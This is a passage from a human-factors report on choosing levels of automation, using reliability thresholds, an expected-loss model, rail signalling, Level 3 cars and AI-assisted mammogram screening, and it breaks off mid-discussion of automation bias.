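In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon looked for a reliability below which people would do better without an aid. According to Rein and colleagues, Wickens and Dixon collected 16 studies in which people had an imperfect aid, could see all the raw data themselves, and knew or had learned that the aid made mistakes. The studies contained 35 comparisons of aided and unaided work. Each comparison scored 1 if the aid helped significantly, −1 if it did significant harm, and 0 otherwise. A few scored 2 or −2 where studies had tested several reliabilities. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

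The data behind this figure are thin, though people often treat it as a rule. Only 5 of the 16 studies contained any comparison in which an aid did significant harm. The later estimate of 65% by Rein and colleagues is only weak confirmation, because 9 of their 12 studies came from the original set. They improved on the original method by using effect sizes instead of scores, since a score of 0 can mean either no effect or too few participants. However, all the negative effects came from two studies by one research group with very similar tasks, and without those studies there would be no crossing point to estimate.

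Reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in how much the aids helped. The next table shows some of the results Rein and colleagues collected, as differences from unaided work, measured in standard deviations.

| Task and participants | Reliability | Type of error | Effect of the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated flight, students | 60% | False alarms only | −2.23 and −2.37 |
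| Simulated flight, students | 60% | Misses only | −1.01 and +0.37 |
| Artificial visual search | 67% | Unknown | +2.89 and +3.23 |
| Air traffic control, certified controllers | 67% | Misses only | +0.07 |
| Air traffic control, certified controllers | 75% | False alarms only | +0.49 |

The controllers' results fit a reliability threshold near two-thirds, though the two aids also differed in the kind of error they made. In the other rows, aids with nearly the same reliability range from very harmful to very helpful. In the flight simulation, an aid that raised many false alarms did more harm than one that missed most of the events, although both were right 60% of the time.

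Overall reliability can also be misleading. When one pair in 100 is in conflict, the hypothetical computer in the previous example is right about 95% of the time, even though most of its warnings are false. A computer that never gave a warning would be right 99% of the time. A reliability threshold therefore means little until the designer decides which harmless cases to count. The same problem arose in assessing the FAA's Conflict Probe.

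*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) puts the threshold at about 75% reliability and notes that people may keep depending on an aid below that point, even though they would do better without it. They do adjust to some extent. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) pooled earlier studies and found that people were less likely to follow alarms without checking when more of the alarms were false, and more likely to compare the aid's advice with other information when the aid performed worse. In his own experiment with two simultaneous tasks, participants accepted some loss of accuracy in detecting threats so that they could attend to the other task. Relying on a poor aid can therefore be sensible for someone short of time, even though it looks like a mistake when only the aided task is scored.

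A designer can use the 70% figure as a warning that an aid below it, such as one that is right only two times out of three, needs strong evidence in its favour. But 90% reliability does not by itself put an aid in the acceptable range, because a reliability figure does not measure the consequences of a mistake.

### A worked example

To bring reliability and cost together with the human evidence, one can write the expected loss per decision at a given level of automation as

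loss = (1 − *p*) × *r* + *p* × *k* × *f*.

Here *p* is the share of decisions in which the automation fails, and *r* is the rate of errors that remain when it works. People do not recover from a share *f* of the failures, and each unrecovered failure costs *k* times as much as a routine error. Both *r* and *f* come from tests with people, and the experiments on failure are meant to measure *f*. The secondary criteria are *p* and *k*.

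The figures in the next table are invented. Controllers working by hand make 5 errors in every 100 decisions, so manual work has a loss of .05.

| Level | *r* | *f* | Loss if *p* = .05 and *k* = 1 | Loss if *p* = .001 and *k* = 1 | Loss if *p* = .05 and *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | .049 | .08 | .0506 | .0490 | .0866 |
| 4 | .030 | .20 | .0385 | .0302 | .1285 |
| 6 | .024 | .45 | .0453 | .0244 | .2478 |
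| 8 | .020 | .70 | .0540 | .0207 | .3690 |

At level 4 in the first case, for instance, the loss is .95 × .030 + .05 × 1 × .20 = .0385. If the automation fails in 5% of decisions and a failure is no worse than a routine error, levels 4 and 6 beat manual work. Level 5 presumably does too, if its values lie between theirs. Level 8 is too high because people recover from so few of its failures. Level 2 is too low because it prevents so few routine errors that the occasional failure more than cancels the gain.

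With a failure rate of one in 1,000, all four levels beat manual work and the highest is best. If the failure rate stays at its original value but each failure costs ten times as much, no level beats manual work. People behave the same way in all three cases, since *r* and *f* don't change, but the range is narrow in the first case, wide in the second and empty in the third.

Setting the loss equal to the manual loss of .05 gives the highest failure rate at which each level is still worth having:

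*p* = (.05 − *r*) / (*k* × *f* − *r*).

| Level | Highest failure rate if *k* = 1 | Highest failure rate if *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2% | 0.13% |
| 4 | 11.8% | 1.0% |
| 6 | 6.1% | 0.58% |
| 8 | 4.4% | 0.43% |

Level 4 tolerates the most failures in both columns, but it requires 88% reliability in one and 99% in the other, so no single threshold, such as 70%, could be right for both. As the automation improves, the range widens from level 4 to include the more automated levels first, and then level 2.

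The example treats *f* as fixed, but people expect failures less when they are rarer, so *f* probably rises as *p* falls. This can matter a great deal when errors are serious. If *p* is .001 and a failure does 100 times as much harm as a routine error, only level 4 beats manual work, and only barely (a loss of .04997 against .05). If the long run of correct suggestions has also made controllers less watchful, so that *f* at level 4 rises from .20 to .25, the loss becomes .055 and no level beats manual work. Designers should therefore measure recovery again after improving the automation.

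The failure rate is often uncertain. To be 95% confident that *p* is below .001, engineers would need to see about 3,000 representative decisions without a failure. For a new tool, it is prudent to calculate the range using the highest failure rate consistent with the test results.

The comparison with manual work also shows only whether automation is an improvement. If the authority allowed a loss of at most .04, the first case would lose level 6 and keep only level 4. Expected value can also obscure rare disasters when there are many small savings. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss other decision criteria. A regulator might, for example, limit the share of decisions that end in an unrecovered failure (*p* × *f*). With a limit of 1% and a failure rate of 5%, level 6 would again be too high, however many routine errors it prevented.

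### When no level is acceptable

If the range is empty, the simplest response is to keep the work manual, but only if people can do it to the required standard by hand. In the third case of the example, controllers would still make 5 errors in 100 decisions, which is better than any of the tools would achieve.

Designers can also try to improve the automation. With *k* at 10, level 4 becomes worthwhile once failures fall from 5% to about 1% of decisions. They might instead make failures less serious, for example by spacing aircraft farther apart so that a bad turn more often causes delay than danger. If this lowered *k* from 10 to about 2, level 4 would be worthwhile at the original failure rate. Better displays and training would have to do much more to achieve the same result, lowering *f* at level 4 from .20 to about .04.

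A more radical response is to remove the need for anyone to take over. Google's self-driving car project, now Waymo, moved towards full autonomy after trying shared control. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes how, in autumn 2012, the company let employees from outside the development team use its Lexus cars on the motorway part of their commute. The volunteers drove to the motorway and merged manually, then settled into a single lane and switched on the self-driving feature.

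Google decided against a car that would share the driving in this way. The Verge's *Google points out that people suck at taking control of semi-autonomous cars* (2015) reports that it did so because people are poor at taking back control. Fortune (2015) reported that Google had introduced a prototype with no pedals or steering wheel, so a passenger could not take over. This is the company's own account, given three years after the tests. It supports the general concern about supervising a car, but it does not give a recovery rate that another designer could use.

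Removing the driver's role also removes one source of recovery, so *f* becomes 1 unless the machine can make itself safe. Suppose a fully automatic system has a routine error rate of .018 and its failures cause ten times the loss of routine errors. Compared with the manual loss of .05, the system would be acceptable only if it failed in no more than 0.3% of decisions. If it could bring itself to a safe stop in nine failures out of ten, it could fail in up to about 3%. A safe stop is easier to arrange for a lift than for a car on a motorway, and hardest for an aircraft in flight.

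### Letting the level change

The remaining possibility is to vary the level with the situation. Suppose that the tool in the worked example fails in 0.1% of decisions in clear weather and 5% in storms, that 10% of all decisions fall in storms, and that *k* is 10. Using Level 8 all the time gives a loss of .061, which is worse than manual work, and using Level 4 all the time gives .042. If the controllers use Level 8 in clear weather and work by hand in storms, the loss is .029.

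This assumes that controllers who have watched a level 8 tool all morning can work by hand as well as anyone when the storm arrives. The experiments on failure give reason to doubt this assumption. The arrangement would still beat constant level 4 unless the controllers' loss during storms more than tripled, but a designer should measure that loss before relying on the arrangement.

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, distinguishes adaptive automation, in which the system changes the level of automation, from adaptable automation, in which the user does. Adaptive systems need a trigger, which can be an event such as an emergency, a sign of the user's state such as high workload, or a drop in the user's performance.

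Johnson pooled 35 studies of both kinds of system. Compared with manual work or a fixed level of automation, varying the level improved task performance by about 0.35 standard deviations and safety-related measures by about 0.30, and it reduced workload by about 0.50. Triggers based on the operator's state gave the largest gains, and those based on their performance gave the smallest. Some operators found it stressful to know that the machine would step in when they faltered.

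These averages are encouraging, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from varying the level of automation. Part of it may come from comparisons with manual work, where any reasonable aid would have helped. The estimates also seem rough, since all three have a confidence interval of exactly 0.25 on either side, which would be a strange coincidence if each came from a separate analysis of different data. Only two of the studies tested how well people worked by hand afterwards. One found no difference from fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline.

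Two recent experiments examined who should control the change. Asia Research News' *AI autonomously taking over tasks may not reduce employees' mental workload* describes a study led by Jie Xu of Lingnan University, in which 92 students did three tasks at once in a flight simulation. In a first session without help, their accuracy in tracking a target with a joystick fell from 76% to 55% when the workload rose sharply. In a second session, a system that took over tasks by itself helped them most at such peaks. When the workload fell again, students who decided for themselves when to hand over and take back tasks did better, perhaps because they had kept track of what was going on. Students whose system took over by itself also became more tired.

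Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 US Army aviators on a similar set of tasks. A model of the pilot's workload determined when automation should step in, and the change was forced in some sessions and voluntary in others. When it was voluntary, pilots understood the situation considerably better and were better at judging how far to rely on the automation. Displays that explained the automation's state and reasons increased pilots' workload and worsened their understanding of the situation. Johnson recommends such displays, and experiments with nuclear crews and air traffic tasks found benefits from showing more. The aviators had several other tasks to watch, so the extra information may have taken more attention than it saved. All four conditions used adaptive automation, so the experiment does not show that varying the level of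 automation is better than fixing it.

Both experiments favour letting the person change the level of automation, except at peaks of workload, when she may be too busy to do so. A designer can also automate this decision to different degrees. The system can suggest more help (level 4), provide it on approval (level 5), or provide it unless the person objects (level 6). The designer can test these options like any others, and the tests should include changes that the person doesn't notice, such as the one that contributed to the Asiana accident.

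Using workload as the trigger is particularly risky because the system then provides the most automation when people are busiest, and the complacency experiments found that people miss failures mainly when they have other tasks to do. *f* is therefore likely to be highest when the level of automation is highest. A designer who sets an adaptive system's upper bound from an average over the whole shift will set it too high, so the tests have to include failures during peaks in workload.

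### Choosing the weights

Different criteria can favour different levels, and the 2000 paper gives no weights for settling such conflicts. The expected-loss formula only partly avoids this problem, because workload, situation awareness and skill affect the result only if they change *r* or *f*. If a level exhausts controllers without causing more errors during a two-hour test, their exhaustion does not add to the expected loss.

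With the formula, much of the disagreement about which level to choose becomes disagreement about *k*, or how many times as bad an unrecovered failure is as a routine error. In the worked example with a failure rate of one in 1,000, level 8 has the lowest loss of the four if *k* is below about 16. Level 6 is best between 16 and 24, and level 4 between 24 and 100. Above 100, manual work is best. Two people who accept every measurement can therefore choose different levels. Someone who thinks a failure is ten times as bad as a routine error would choose level 8, while someone who thinks it is thirty times as bad would choose level 4.

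Raja Parasuraman's *Designing automation for human use* (2000) reviews both the qualitative method and several quantitative models, and calls integrating them an important need for future research. Until there is an agreed way to combine them, a designer can at least publish the values at which the choice of level would change. An airline or regulator may find it hard to say whether a failure is 20 or 22 times as bad as a routine error, but in this example it would not need to, because level 6 is best in both cases.

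## How integration cost, running cost and liability decide the final level

Even when people agree on how bad a failure would be, several levels of automation may be acceptable. The choice among them then depends on the cost of fitting the automation into the existing system, the cost of building and running it, and liability, which is the legal duty to pay for harm. These criteria can justify any level within the acceptable range, including the lowest, but not a level outside it. Parasuraman and colleagues listed these criteria in 2000 without developing them, so the details have to come from cases.

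### Choosing by cost inside the range

Suppose that the acceptable range for a conflict tool runs from level 4 to level 6. Level 4 costs 2 million to install and 1 million a year to run, while level 6 costs 8 million to install and 0.4 million a year to run, because controllers spend less time on each conflict. If *I* is the cost of installation, *R* the yearly running cost and *T* the number of years in service, the total (ignoring interest) is

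*I* + *R* × *T*.

The two levels cost the same after 10 years, so level 4 is cheaper if the radar system it depends on will be replaced in eight years, and level 6 if the radar will last fifteen. If the engineers left out the 0.3 million a year that updates to the level 6 tool cost, the correct break-even point is 20 years.

The prices of level 3 and level 7 do not matter, because both are outside the range. An organisation that cannot afford any level in the range has to accept less traffic or change something else, as it would if the range were empty.

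The bounds already reflect a judgement about money, because the designer chose the largest tolerable loss *D*, and an authority that tolerated no loss would have to forbid most automation. Anyone who thinks *D* is too strict can argue for changing it, but should do so for every design, before knowing which supplier's bid would benefit. Cost should not reopen the question for a single design, because the savings from a higher level appear in the first year's budget, while slower recovery from failures may do no visible harm for years. When it does, much of the harm falls on people who had no part in the saving.

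### What integration consists of

Integration cost has at least six parts. The table compares a tool that only warns of conflicts with one that chooses turns and sends them to the aircraft.

| Part | Tool that warns | Tool that chooses and sends turns |
|---|---|---|
| Interfaces to existing equipment | Reads radar data | Also transmits commands, alongside the controller's own |
| Data | Positions, headings and speeds | Also weather, closed airspace and each aircraft's limits |
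| Testing and certification | Checks of predictions against recorded traffic | Simulation of traffic that the tool's decisions have changed |
| Training | Reading the warnings | Also recovering from bad turns, and regular manual practice |
| Procedures | What to do about a warning | Also who may approve, cancel or overrule a turn |
| Upkeep | Repairs and corrections | Also new rules whenever routes or priorities change |

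The costs of data, testing and upkeep tend to jump when the machine starts choosing what to do. For example, engineers can test a warning tool by running it on last year's radar recordings and counting how many conflicts it would have found. But once a tool turns an aircraft, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next, so the engineers need a simulator that predicts how pilots, controllers and other aircraft would respond. They also have to agree with the controllers on what counts as a good turn.

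The cost of interfaces and procedures jumps one step later, when the machine begins to act. A faulty connection that only reads radar data can mislead the controller, but one that sends commands can also move an aircraft. This pattern comes from reasoning and a few cases, not from a level-by-level comparison of budgets, and a particular project may differ. For example, an airport that already sends instructions by digital message has paid for part of the interface.

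Training costs are easy to underestimate because much of the training recurs. Under the invented figures for skill loss in an earlier example, controllers needed manual practice every 24 weeks at level 4 and every 6 weeks at level 6. For 200 controllers in four-hour sessions, practice would take about 1,700 hours a year at level 4 and 6,900 at level 6, a difference of roughly three full-time controllers' working time. A budget that omits this practice makes level 6 look cheaper than it is, and cutting the practice later would lower the upper bound.

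### Three ways to signal trains

British railways offer a real choice between levels. Signallers authorise trains to move and decide which goes first at a junction. In *Impact of Automation* (2015), Balfe, Sharples and Wilson compared three arrangements that were in wide use on the network:

- Under manual control, the signaller sets the route for every train on a computer workstation.
- With pre-set routes, she sets up a path once, and every train that arrives at its start follows it. If a train has to go another way, she cancels the path and sets a different one.
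- With automatic route setting, the computer uses the timetable to set routes for all trains and resolves conflicts between them.

Pre-set routes mainly automate the action. The signaller still decides where each train should go, and Balfe and colleagues rated the decision automation at the same level as in manual control. Automatic route setting also takes over most of the analysis and the decisions. Manual control and both forms of automation include interlocking, a safety mechanism that prevents signallers from setting conflicting routes. A poor choice therefore mostly causes delay, which makes high decision automation easier to accept in rail signalling than in air traffic control.

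Six signallers from a large London signal box took part, each with at least five years' experience there. They worked with each arrangement for half an hour in the box's training simulator, and the order varied. After 15 minutes, the experimenters closed a platform at a busy station, so the signallers had to send trains around it and manage the delays. Every two minutes, the signallers rated their workload on a nine-point scale designed for their job. The simulator scored the whole half hour against the timetable.

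| Measure | Manual control | Pre-set routes | Automatic route setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload in normal running (1 to 9) | 4.40 | 3.31 | 1.77 |
| Workload after the platform closed | 5.52 | 4.37 | 3.69 |
| Performance score | 75.2% | 81.8% | 84.8% |
| Standard deviation of the score | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.9 |

Automatic route setting gave the lowest workload in both phases and the most consistent performance. But the platform closure roughly doubled its workload rating, which rose by 1.9 points compared with 1.1 for each of the other arrangements. The paper gives the rise under manual control as 1.22, so one of its figures must be slightly wrong. Signallers who had mostly been watching suddenly had to understand the situation and route trains around the closed platform. Balfe and colleagues compared this to clumsy automation, though it lacks the worst feature of clumsy automation because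 the automated arrangement was still the easiest to work with during the disruption.

The ratings probably reflect mental as well as physical work. Under manual control, signallers did not use the trackerball more after the closure than before, but their workload rose.

On these figures, moving from manual control to pre-set routes, the middle level, gave 69% of the total gain in performance and 41% of the total reduction in workload in normal running, or 63% during disruption. Two of the six signallers scored higher with pre-set routes than with automatic route setting. Balfe and colleagues concluded that the middle level could provide much of the benefit, potentially with less cost and complexity.

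The part of that conclusion about benefit has some support, though from only six people. The 3-point difference between pre-set routes and automatic route setting was not significant. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published test statistic, runs from about −2 to +8 points. Automatic route setting might therefore be no better for punctuality than pre-set routes, or it might add a further gain larger than the one observed from pre-set routes.

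The experiment did not measure cost. Pre-set routes are plausibly cheaper, because they do not need the timetable of every train or a method for deciding between trains. Automatic route setting also needs upkeep. Balfe and colleagues note that its algorithms cannot allow for every circumstance or for timetable changes made since their design. Each new timetable can make the decisions a little worse unless someone pays to revise the software. Without prices, a railway cannot tell whether the last 3 points are expensive, but they might be worth a good deal on a congested line where one late train delays many others.

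Existing equipment also affects the price. Some British signal boxes still used levers or push-button panels when the paper appeared, while automatic route setting had developed alongside computer workstations. A box with levers would probably have to replace its controls as well, so the same level of automation could require a complete rebuild there but only a modest upgrade at a box that already had workstations.

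Signallers also spent effort controlling the automation. They can place an electronic reminder on a signal to stop anyone from setting a route past it. The reminder is meant as a safety device, but signallers also use it to hold back automatic route setting when they disagree with its plans. They spent several times as long placing reminders with automatic route setting as with the other two arrangements, although the platform was closed in all three. A purchaser could easily miss this extra work, because it appears in neither the supplier's price nor the maintenance budget. A simpler way of telling the computer what to do might reduce it.

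None of this shows that automatic route setting is within the acceptable range. Balfe and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, partly because no validated method existed for rail signalling. They also could not measure how often the automation would have been wrong during the disruption, because the signallers forced it to make the right decisions. With automatic route setting, signallers sat back and watched for about 365 seconds of each 15-minute half, compared with 22 seconds under manual control. That could be sensible rest or the start of complacency. The test was much shorter than a shift, and the route setting never failed outright. A railway would have to settle these questions before choosing a level of automation on price.

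### A car that drives until it asks for help

Conditional driving automation, level 3 on the SAE scale for cars, is one level above partial automation, which the driver must supervise. At level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, and the person may do something else but must take over when the car signals. Two German manufacturers sold level 3 systems and then dropped them from their new flagship models, in large part because of cost.

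Mercedes-Benz was first, with its Drive Pilot system. According to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*, the system met the international requirements in December 2021 and went on sale in Germany in May 2022. It initially worked at up to 60 km/h in dense motorway traffic, and a later version raised the limit to 95 km/h. The American version worked only up to about 64 km/h, in daylight and good weather, on approved motorways (in California and Nevada, according to WardsAuto).

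BMW followed in March 2024 with Personal Pilot L3 for the 7 Series. BMW Group announced in *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023) that drivers could temporarily turn their attention away from the road at up to 60 km/h. BMWBlog reports that the system did not work in construction zones, in rain or below 3°C.

#### Why letting the driver look away is expensive

A driver who is watching the road is the backup for the steering and brakes. If an electric steering motor fails, she can take hold of the wheel at once. A driver who is reading first has to put down the book, look up and understand the traffic. If this takes her ten seconds, the car covers about 170 metres at 60 km/h or 360 metres at 130 km/h, and it has to be able to steer and brake throughout, whichever part has failed.

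For this reason, level 3 needs a second means of steering and braking and a second power supply. Mercedes-Benz representatives told WardsAuto that the sensors and central computer of the company's newer partial automation could also serve a future level 3 system, and that the main addition would be fully redundant steering, braking and power. This part of the cost comes all at once, when the designer decides that the driver may stop watching, rather than gradually as the software improves.

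Testing becomes more expensive too. According to GearCrushers' *BMW and Mercedes just proved Tesla was right about self driving*, a McKinsey study found that developing, testing and validating software costs four to seven times more at level 3 than at lower levels. Fleetpoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy* puts the total development cost of level 3 at up to $1.5 billion, about twice that of level 2, but names no source. Both ratios could be right, since software is only part of the total, but neither is reliable enough to use in a budget. Approval adds to the expense because manufacturers in the United States have to obtain it state by state.

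#### Who pays after a crash

heise's *Autonomous Driving* points out that the driver remains fully responsible with partial automation. For level 3, Interia's *BMW i Mercedes wycofują się z flagowego projektu* states that responsibility passes to the manufacturer while the system is driving. Fleetpoint says only that it may pass, which is the safer wording because liability depends on national law and the circumstances of the crash. In Germany, the owner's compulsory insurance normally compensates the victim first, whether the driver or the system was driving, and the insurer may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. If the system had issued a takeover request and the driver did not respond, the parties may argue over whether the request came in time. The manufacturer then needs a record of whether the system was driving and when it issued the request.

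Liability differs from the other costs because much of it is a transfer from one party to another. Suppose a car drives 20,000 km on motorways over its life in conditions that suit the system. It has 0.5 crashes per million kilometres with partial automation and 0.3 with level 3, and each crash costs €50,000. With partial automation, drivers and their insurers pay an expected €500 per car. With level 3, the expected cost falls to €300, but if the manufacturer has to pay it, the manufacturer's own costs rise even though the total is €200 lower.

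These invented figures show how liability can lead a company to choose a lower level of automation than society would. The manufacturer could in principle add €300 to the price, which the buyer would recover through cheaper insurance. But insurers may be slow to lower premiums for a system with little crash history, and the manufacturer may worry about rare lawsuits with very large damages. A designer working for a public authority should count the total cost, though a car company will mostly consider what it has to pay itself.

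Making drivers liable also doesn't keep them attentive. They look away from the road more with partial automation than when driving by hand, even though the law already holds them responsible. A company can therefore escape liability by choosing a level at which the driver supervises poorly, and that level could be above the upper bound.

#### What the manufacturers have said

In a question session at its annual conference on 12 March (BMW Group, 2026), BMW confirmed that it was dropping the system. BMWBlog quotes the company as explaining that "demand for this was not at a stage where we could be profitable". The company's announcement, *The new BMW 7 Series*, describes level 2 assistance, with hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h in many European countries.

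The evidence on Mercedes-Benz is less direct. Its representatives told WardsAuto that the updated S-Class would have an advanced level 2 system in the United States instead of the planned level 3 system. The company's factsheet *MB.DRIVE* (2026) lists only systems that leave the driver responsible and does not mention Drive Pilot. Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* reports that the chief technology officer, Jörg Burzer, suggested to journalists that the company had moved before it knew what customers wanted.

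Both companies still intend to offer greater automation. BMW says it will return to higher levels once it has a workable business model. Motor1 reports that Mercedes-Benz intends to skip to level 4, at which nobody has to supervise or take over within the permitted conditions. But according to Auto.cz, the head of assistance systems at Mercedes-Benz said in June that the company was not abandoning level 3, and it is still working on a version for speeds up to 130 km/h, with no date. Level 3 has therefore been withdrawn from the current models but not abandoned. Carscoops reports that Stellantis is making a similar retreat.

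#### A safety limit that made the product poor value

The prices help explain the weak demand. BMW's level 3 option in Germany cost €5,110 according to BMWBlog, or €6,000 according to heise. The level 2 package in BMW's iX3 costs €1,450. At the lower level 3 price, the difference is about €3,700. A buyer who kept the car for five years and spent 20 hours a year in slow motorway traffic in dry, mild weather would have paid about €37 extra for each hour in which she could look away from the road.

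Restricting level 3 to low speeds and good weather makes it safer because the car has more time to deal with problems. But it also reduces the hours when the buyer can use the system, while the redundant brakes cost the same however rarely she uses it. The conditions in which a level is acceptable under the primary criteria may therefore be too narrow to justify its cost. Allowing higher speeds would make the system more valuable, but the manufacturer would first have to show that drivers can still take over safely, or that the car can cope if they don't.

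Cost may not fully explain the withdrawals. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) argues that BMW had managed, but not solved, the problem of handing control back to the driver. Neither manufacturer has cited safety as a reason, so the withdrawals are not evidence that level 3 exceeds the upper bound.

The new systems need constant supervision, so they do less of the driving than the old ones, but they work in a much wider range of conditions. They operate at higher speeds, and some also handle junctions and traffic lights in cities. A manufacturer therefore can't justify a new system by its lower SAE level. It has to test whether drivers can supervise a car at 130 km/h or in city traffic, because experience with level 3 in traffic jams doesn't show this.

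### When the savings come from removing people

Cost usually favours a lower level when the higher one needs redundant equipment and more testing, but it favours the higher level when that would let an organisation employ fewer people. This shift can be sudden, because an employer saves a salary only when a whole post disappears.

Suppose ten controllers work each shift. A level 4 tool saves 8% of their work, level 5 saves 9.5%, and level 6 saves 12%. The first two save less than one controller's work, so every post remains. Level 6 saves the work of 1.2 controllers, so one post can go. If the upper bound is level 5, no level in the acceptable range saves any salaries.

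Removing the post also changes the range. Each of the nine remaining controllers handles about 11% more traffic, which may raise the lower bound. After a failure, one fewer person is available to sort out the aircraft, which may lower the upper bound. A range of 4 to 5 for ten controllers could easily be empty for nine. The business case therefore has to use bounds measured with nine controllers, not ten.

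The rail experiment shows that workload in normal running can be a misleading guide to how large an area each signaller could cover. With automatic route setting, signallers rated their workload at only 1.77 out of 9, and the platform closure raised the rating to 3.69 within the same half hour. Nobody tested how high it would have gone in a larger area, but disruption is when the signallers would be needed most. Staff shortages, as well as the wish to save money, can motivate plans for larger areas. The signal box was so short of staff that Balfe and colleagues had trouble recruiting even six participants, and an organisation that can't fill its posts may see automation as the only way to keep the service running.

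Long-haul aviation is a documented case of this pressure. Flights that are too long for two pilots carry one or two more, so that some can rest while two remain at the controls. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency considered a proposal for single-pilot cruising, which would let two pilots cover flights that now need three or more. The saving depends on the smaller crew, because better automation with the present crew might make the flight easier or safer, but the airline would still pay the same number of pilots.

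The agency found too little evidence that such flights would be as safe as current ones, and under the bounding method no saving can make up for that.

Uber had made a comparable reduction, from two people in each test car to one, before the fatal crash in Tempe. A second person might have noticed the danger or objected to the operator's use of her phone, although nobody can know. Cost may not have been Uber's main reason for the change. Whatever the reason, tests with two people could not have shown that one was enough.

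Staff cuts are also harder to reverse than most software changes. An organisation can switch a tool from level 6 back to level 4 overnight, but may need years to train replacements for controllers it has let go. It would be safer to run the higher level with the full team first, have the smaller team handle failures in a simulator, and cut posts only if its recovery times stay within the tolerable loss. The salaries for that trial period belong in the integration cost. In the example with ten controllers, a two-year trial would delay the saving of one post per shift by two years, and might show that no saving is possible.

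## The whole method applied to breast cancer screening

Screening programmes invite healthy women for regular mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) to find cancers before they cause symptoms. In many programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either sees something suspicious, the two discuss the case and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. The work is repetitive because fewer than 1 in 100 women screened has cancer. Radiologists are also scarce.

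Mammogram reading is a good function for testing the whole method because researchers have tried several ways of giving part of it to AI, some of them on tens of thousands of women. None of these studies set out to find a lower or upper limit on automation, so the limits drawn here are this report's own, and the people who ran the studies might draw them elsewhere.

The candidate designs differ mainly in how many radiologists look at a mammogram.

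| Design | What the AI does | Radiologists per low-risk mammogram | Radiologists per high-risk mammogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading | Nothing | 2 | 2 |
| Marking | Shows readers marks or scores | 2 | 2 |
| Sorting | Also decides whether one or two radiologists read | 1 | 2 |
| Replacement | Takes the place of the second reader | 1 | 1 |
| Clearing | Declares low-risk mammograms normal by itself | 0 | 1 or 2 |

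The list runs roughly from least to most automated, but the last two designs are hard to rank. With clearing, no human reads the low-risk mammograms, but two radiologists may still read each of the others, which is more than with replacement.

### Detection and workload

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested sorting by randomly assigning 105,934 women to sorting or to double reading without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the interim result for the first 80,033 women, in which the rise in detection just missed statistical significance. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported detection, recalls and workload for the full trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*,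 added the interval cancers, which are those found between screenings or within two years of the last one.

| Measure | Sorting | Double reading | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| Women recalled, per 1,000 | 20.9 | 19.4 | 1.08 (0.99 to 1.17) |
| Recalled without having cancer, per 1,000 | 14.6 | 14.5 | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) |
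| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |
| Readings per woman | 1.15 | 2.07 | 0.56 |

Sorting easily passes the comparison test for a lower bound, but passing does not make it the minimum. Double reading is accepted practice, so a programme with a satisfactory detection rate and enough radiologists needs no automation.

A shortage of readers can raise the lower bound. At MASAI's rates, a service that screens 100,000 women a year needs about 207,000 readings for double reading and 115,000 for sorting. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest that each reader should handle between 3,500 and 11,000 mammograms a year. At 11,000 each, double reading takes 19 readers and sorting takes 11. A service with 15 readers cannot provide double reading, and marking would not help because it still requires both readers, so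 the service's lower bound is sorting.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed 461,818 women screened at 12 sites in the German PRAIM study, which tested marking. The software tagged the least suspicious mammograms as normal. If a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert appeared with the area marked. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, a rise of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled about as many women either way. The safety net led them to 204 cancers that they had at first passed as normal.

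### Why the two studies support different claims

Random assignment made MASAI's two groups alike, on average, in everything except how radiologists read the mammograms. The rise in detection is therefore due to the AI, unless it arose by chance. But the trial tested only one AI system, at four sites in one region. It also tested the AI's sorting of mammograms and its marks on them together, so it cannot show which led to the extra cancers being found.

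PRAIM is better evidence that AI can work in ordinary practice, because it covered 119 radiologists and mammography machines from five makers. Its weakness is that radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI software, sometimes after seeing its tag. Some used the AI software to read the mammograms it had tagged normal, then went back to their old software for the rest. The mammograms read without AI therefore contained more cancers from the start.

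The team learned of this during the study and changed its analysis to give most weight to mammograms that were about as likely to be read with AI as without it. Whether AI appears to raise or lower recalls depends on this statistical adjustment. In the raw figures, radiologists recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without. After adjustment, the figures were 37.4 and 38.3.

Eisemann and colleagues checked the model with a placebo analysis, in which the AI should have had no effect, and took the result as a sign that no bias remained. The estimate was close to zero (0.8%), but its confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so there could still be a bias about two-thirds as large as the reported gain in detection. Some of the researchers were also employed by the maker of the software. It seems safest to take the size of the effect from MASAI and to use PRAIM as a sign that the effect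 goes in the same direction elsewhere.

### What radiologists do when the AI is wrong

In screening, the automation fails during ordinary work, whenever the AI gives a low score to a mammogram with cancer. The reader then has to find the cancer despite the score.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions supposedly from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

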